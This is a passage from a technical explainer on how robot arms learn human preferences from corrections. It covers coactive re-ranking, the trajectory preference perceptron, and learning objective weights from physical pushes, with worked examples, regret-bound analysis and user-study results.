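One of the score's two parts describes how the object in the gripper relates to nearby objects. Each object has labels such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic, and the algorithm learns weights for pairs of labels. A correction that keeps a glass of water away from a laptop can therefore also affect how the robot carries coffee near a phone. For each nearby object, the features include its distance in three directions and whether it lies directly below the carried object.

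The other part has 75 features of the motion: 27 describe the positions of the elbow and wrist, 28 describe how the carried object tilts and shakes, and 20 describe its distance from the goal and from surrounding surfaces. Most have separate values for the beginning, middle and end of the movement, because a tilt that is harmful midway through one task may be necessary at the end of another.

Users could correct the robot in three ways:

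- **Re-ranking:** The user watches the sampled trajectories in order on a screen and clicks the first one that is better than the robot's top choice.
- **Moving a waypoint by hand:** The user takes hold of the limp arm and moves it to a better position for one waypoint.
- **Editing a waypoint on screen:** The user drags the waypoint in a simulator. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, added this method for the PR2, a household research robot whose arms lack the limp mode.

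On the mug path, lowering one waypoint from 0.5 to 0.3 m reduces the height count from 1.5 to 1.3, so the update lowers the height weight by 0.2. The person doesn't have to fix the other two waypoints, because the lower weight affects the whole next path.

The theory fits re-ranking better than it fits the other two methods. The proof's first step requires the proposal to score at least as well as the reply under the current weights. This always holds when the user picks from the ranked list. But moving a waypoint can create a path that the planner never sampled, and that path might already score higher than the proposal.

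### How well did it work?

Jain and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 16 supermarket checkout tasks for Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. The tasks included moving a cereal box, an egg carton and a knife with a person nearby. An expert rated 1,300 trajectories from 1 to 5, and the researchers used these ratings only for evaluation. The 2016 paper added 35 household tasks for the PR2, such as pouring water, with 2,100 rated trajectories.

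Their main measure, nDCG@1, divides the rating of the algorithm's top choice by the best rating available. If the best trajectory is rated 5, a score of 0.89 means the top choice is rated about 4.5. The table gives average scores over 20 rounds of feedback for algorithms that began with no training.

| Method | Checkout tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with no preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
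| Hand-coded rules | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Online maximum margin planning | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Trajectory preference perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The hand-coded rules did fairly well at checkout when the main concern was the surrounding objects, scoring 0.77. On tasks where a person was at risk, they scored only 0.33, compared with 0.90 for the trajectory preference perceptron. Some preferences, such as keeping a vase upright, were easy to write as rules, but others, such as not carrying heavy things over fragile ones, were harder.

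The researchers had no optimal demonstrations for maximum margin planning, so they trained it on the users' corrections and treated each one as optimal. Successive partial corrections then contradict each other, and many such contradictions accumulated over time. The algorithm's low scores are strong evidence against treating partial corrections as demonstrations, but the comparison doesn't test inverse reinforcement learning with good demonstrations. Even with corrections, maximum margin planning scored 0.83 on household tasks that mainly concerned the carried object, not far below the trajectory preference perceptron's 0.93.

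A closer test of full supervision used a ranking algorithm trained on the expert's ratings for other tasks. On a new task, it did better than the trajectory preference perceptron at first, but the perceptron overtook it after about five corrections. The ranking algorithm could not adapt to the new task without expert ratings for it.

The features also account for much of the algorithm's performance. With only the 28 features for tilt and shaking, it scored 0.86 at checkout, nearly as high as with all the features. The regret bound cannot explain such fast learning. With α = 0.5, R = ‖θ*‖ = 1 and no slack, the bound is still about 1.8 after five corrections, and regret can never exceed 2.

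Five people from outside the project then trained Baxter on ten checkout tasks, correcting it until they were satisfied. On average, they needed about three re-rankings, two corrections by hand and 5.5 minutes per task. They relied more on moving the arm as the tasks became harder, because doing so let them fix a particular waypoint precisely. Their ratings of their own final trajectories averaged 3.8 out of 5.

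Only two people trained the PR2, and both already knew the simulator software. The researchers noticed that users found it harder to correct waypoints on screen than by moving the arm. These studies show that people can train an arm with a few partial corrections. Jain and colleagues also argue that such corrections are easier to give than demonstrations, but nobody in the studies gave full demonstrations for comparison.

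Coactive learning also suits written text. In 2012, Shivaswamy and Joachims used corrections to a machine translation as an example. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (2024), Tucker, Brantley and colleagues applied it to users' edits of text from language models. The model can learn from an edited draft as long as it is better than the original, even if it is still far from ideal.

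## What did the work on physical corrections keep from these methods, and what did it change?

Jain and colleagues' robot learned between attempts, using a person's correction of one path to improve the next. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues had their robot learn during the task. Their update rule is almost the same as the one in coactive learning, but they derived it from a model of why people push the robot.

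### A hidden objective

The person knows the weights θ, but the robot does not. Bajcsy and colleagues describe this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the agent must infer a hidden part of the situation from observations. Here the hidden part is θ, and the observations are the person's pushes.

To learn from a push, the robot needs to know how likely that push would be under each possible θ. Losey and colleagues use this model:

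P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ))

Here x is the arm's state, u_r is the torque from its motors, and u_h is the torque from the person. Q is the total score under θ if the arm makes this combined move and then acts as well as possible. The formula applies the exponential model from maximum entropy IRL to a single push, so the more a push helps, the more likely the person is to make it. It also defines a disturbance exactly, as a push that is equally likely whatever the person wants, so the robot learns nothing from it.

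An exact solution would take too long, because the arm has to respond while the person is still holding it. Losey and colleagues therefore simplify the problem. The robot plans as if it will know θ at the next time step, so it never moves just to find out what the person wants. It keeps only the most probable weights instead of a probability for every possible θ. It also reasons about whole trajectories instead of single actions. At each time step it plans the path ξ_r that scores highest under its current weights, and impedance control keeps the arm close to that path.

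### From a push to a path

Because the robot compares whole paths, it has to work out what path a push implies. It does this with trajectory deformation. Losey and O'Malley (2017) had developed this method, without any learning of objectives, in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Their controller bends the next stretch of the planned path in the direction of the push, and the bent stretch rejoins the original path after a fixed time. The controller is designed to keep jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) low, because human reaching movements also have low jerk.

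They tested it on ten people, who used a wrist exoskeleton to guide a ring around a circle on a screen. The robot followed the circle by itself, but the person had to steer around two obstacles the robot had no information about. Compared with impedance control alone, deformation reduced the average torque people applied from 4.64 to 2.25 N·m, and the share of time they spent pushing from 58% to 21%. The movements were also smoother. Away from the obstacles, the average tracking error rose from 0.016 to 0.027 radians. The increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.073), but a study of ten people could easily miss a real loss of accuracy.

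Bajcsy and colleagues use the bent path, ξ_h, as evidence of what the person wants:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

U_h holds the push at the current moment and zeros at all other times. The constant μ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bend. Bajcsy and colleagues based A on acceleration, while Losey and colleagues based it on velocity, which ties each waypoint to the ones before and after it.

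For the mug's three middle waypoints, the velocity version of A has 2 along its diagonal and −1 next to it. Its inverse spreads a push on the middle waypoint in the proportions ½, 1 and ½. If μ is 0.01 m/N, a 20 N push lowers the middle waypoint by 0.2 m and its neighbours by 0.1 m. The heights become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4 m, so the height count falls by 0.4, from 1.5 to 1.1. Lowering the middle waypoint alone would have reduced it by only 0.2.

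### The update rule

Losey and colleagues then apply the exponential model to paths:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The term with λ is the penalty for effort. Turning this into a probability requires a sum over paths like Z(θ), which is impractical for an arm. Losey and colleagues use Laplace's method, which approximates such a sum from the shape of the function around its peak. They take ξ_r as the peak, which gives

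P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ≈ exp(θ·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

This step is hard to justify in general. The robot chose ξ_r because it scores best under the current weights, but the approximation treats it as best under every value of the weights θ. If the push improves the path, ξ_r cannot be the best under the person's true weights.

The last assumption is that θ probably lies near the robot's initial weights, with a bell-shaped distribution of variance η. The most probable θ then follows from a simple update:

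θ ← θ + η(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

With η = 1 and an initial height weight of 0, the push changes the weight to −0.4. The robot replans immediately, and when the person lets go, the imaginary spring pulls the arm towards the new, lower path.

The new path runs from the original start to the goal, even though the arm is already partway there. If the robot always replanned from the arm's current position, the spring would never stretch and the person would feel no resistance, so they could not tell by touch where the robot planned to go or whether to push again.

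### The match with earlier rules

Both papers acknowledge that the rule resembles earlier ones. If ξ_h is the robot's path with one waypoint moved, the rule is the preference perceptron's update. If ξ_h is a demonstration, it is the online maximum margin planning update without the margin. The methods differ in where the better path comes from and when the robot learns from it.

| Method | Source of the better path | When the weights change |
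|---|---|---|
| Online maximum margin planning | A demonstration or corrected path | Before the next problem |
| Trajectory preference perceptron | A choice from a ranked list, or a moved waypoint | Before the next attempt |
| Learning from pushes | A force, spread along the current path | During the task |

Bajcsy and colleagues also kept the linear objective, with features that an engineer supplies in advance. Impedance control still moves the arm, and if the weights never change, the method reduces to impedance control along a fixed path. If the robot adopts ξ_h as its new plan without changing the weights, the method reduces to trajectory deformation.

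Shared autonomy systems already learned during a task, by inferring which goal a person was steering the robot towards. They learned only the goal position, whereas Bajcsy and colleagues' robot can learn the weight of any feature in its objective, such as height or tilt.

### Does the coactive regret bound carry over?

Neither paper proves a regret bound for learning from pushes. The proof of the preference perceptron's bound needs an exact planner and corrections with a feedback quality of at least α, allowing for some slack.

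Losey and colleagues' planner relies on local optimisation, which can miss the best path. For example, if the height weight is already −1 but the planner is stuck at 0.5 m, the path implied by the push scores −1.1 under the current weights, higher than the robot's own path at −1.5. The correction moves the weight from −1 to −1.4, so the squared length of the weight vector grows by 0.96. With an exact planner, it could grow by at most 0.4² = 0.16 in this round. If this happens often, the proof no longer limits regret.

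The pushes may not meet the other condition either. A person chooses the force at one moment, and the deformation formula fills in the rest of ξ_h. If a vase stands under a neighbouring waypoint, a sensible push could imply a path that hits the vase. If this happens with every push, the slack raises the bound permanently. The proof also assumes a reply in every round, but a person who isn't touching the arm may be satisfied or may not have noticed a problem.

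Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, tried to cover many kinds of correction with one theory, and they note that Bajcsy and colleagues' update resembles theirs. But for the coactive update, their general argument allows total regret to grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so average regret need not shrink. To get the √T rate, they return to the original coactive proof and so need its conditions again.

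The bound therefore carries over only if the planner is exact and the pushes are informative enough. Even then, it is of little use for a single task. With α = 0.5, R = ‖θ*‖ = 1, no slack and initial weights of zero, the bound on average regret after four corrections is 2, which is as large as regret can be. Starting with the wrong objective makes the bound looser. The bound also applies to the paths the robot plans rather than the motion it carries out, and the arm has already carried out part of the old plan by the time the robot improves it.

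### Tests in simulation

Losey and colleagues tested their approximations in a two-dimensional simulation of a point robot carrying coffee. They compared their fast method with a slower one that kept a probability for each possible objective, which was feasible because there were only two. When the simulated person behaved as they had modelled, normalised regret was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for the slower one. They considered this difference negligible compared with how much worse impedance control did. Both methods planned as if θ were about to become known, so the comparison does not show what the robot loses by never testing the person's preferences.

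In another simulation, the person wanted the coffee kept away from a laptop. One robot only took the deformed path ξ_h as its new path, while the other used the same deformation to update its weights. The learning robot followed the preferred path by itself after four corrections, while the deforming robot needed more corrections and more effort from the person. Deformation changes the path only around each push, but a robot that has learned to avoid the laptop replans the whole route. Losey and colleagues did not run this comparison with real people.

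### The 2017 user study

Bajcsy and colleagues compared learning against impedance control on a JACO2, a seven-joint arm made by Kinova. Ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, took part. The arm carried a cup and began each task with the wrong objective. In one task it tilted the cup, in another it carried the cup too high, and in the third it passed over a laptop. Each person did every task twice with each controller, and the researchers varied which controller came first.

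Learning reduced the total force people applied (F(1,116) = 86.29), the time they spent touching the arm (F = 75.52), and the task cost (F = 21.85), which measured how far the relevant feature was from its ideal value. All three results were significant (p < 0.0001). An F value compares the variation between the controllers with the remaining variation, so it does not measure how much effort people saved.

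The participants also rated the robots on seven-point scales, where higher scores are better.

| Survey measure | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Collaborated with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The first three differences were significant, but people did not find the learning robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly.

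The researchers set the objective themselves and showed participants both the robot's original path and the desired one. This let them measure performance against a known target, but they did not test whether the robot could discover a person's own preferences. Each task had only one weight to learn, and the robot already had the relevant feature. The impedance robot could not retain a correction, so its low score for understanding is unsurprising. The results are good evidence that a few pushes can replace continuous pushing when the robot has the right feature, but they do not show that this method is better than other ways of learning.

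### One feature at a time

An accidental movement during a push can mislead the robot, just as it can during a demonstration. If someone lowers the mug and accidentally raises the elbow, changing the height count by −0.4 and the elbow count by +0.3, the standard rule changes both weights. The person then has to undo the change to the elbow weight with another push, which may include another accidental movement.

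In 2018, Bajcsy and the same co-authors proposed changing only one weight at each time step. Ideally, the robot would calculate how its best path would change if it adjusted each weight separately, then choose the weight whose effect most resembled the push. Because this takes too long during a task, the robot instead picks the feature whose count changed most, after scaling the features to make them comparable. In the example, it updates the weight on height and leaves the elbow weight alone. If the elbow count had changed by +0.5, it would have updated only the elbow weight, based on an accidental change.

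Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted the coffee lower but tended to pull the robot towards their own body by mistake. This person corrected the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. The two update rules performed identically when the simulated person made no mistakes.

Twelve people then tried both rules on the JACO2 arm, and the researchers told them how each rule worked. In one task only the weight on height was wrong, and in the other the weight on the cup's orientation was wrong too. When both were wrong, the one-feature rule learned weights significantly closer to the target. When only height was wrong, it protected the cup's orientation better but learned the weight on height less accurately. In both tasks the one-feature rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants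 reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. However, they did not spend significantly less time or use significantly less force correcting the robot.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, studied a case where the robot's motion alone was not enough to identify the relevant feature. The robot had to learn to avoid a laptop that stood beside a harmless cup. When they taught it with examples of its arm moving away from the laptop, none of the four models they tested learned that the laptop was the object to avoid. When they kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead, one model learned a feature close to the correct one. They generated the examples themselves and have not yet tested how ordinary users would choose between moving the robot and moving the objects.

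### When the features are wrong

The one-feature rule helps only if the feature the person cares about is on the robot's list. If the list contains height and tilt but not distance from the laptop, a push away from the laptop may still change the height count, and the robot will treat that change as a preference. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out that keeping track of uncertainty does not solve this, because the robot considers which of its possible objectives is correct but not whether any of them is.

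A weighted sum may also be too simple even when the features are relevant. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 876 corrections from a study in which 120 people supervised a seven-joint arm as it placed blocks in holes. They trained models to score the corrected motion above the motion it replaced, then used the scores to infer where the person wanted the block to go. They measured error as the divergence between the inferred and target distributions. It was 1.574 for a weighted sum and 0.073 for a small neural network with the same features.

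Wang and Fitzgerald also used the robot's behaviour before each correction, assuming that its value to the person fell until they stepped in. Models trained on this earlier behaviour predicted the time until the next correction with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for models trained on the corrections themselves. Bajcsy and colleagues' rule does not use this behaviour, because it changes the weights only while the person is pushing. But Wang and Fitzgerald worked only with recorded data and have not used their models to control a robot. Their features described progress and direction towards a goal, so a weighted sum might do better on a simple preference such as the height of a mug.
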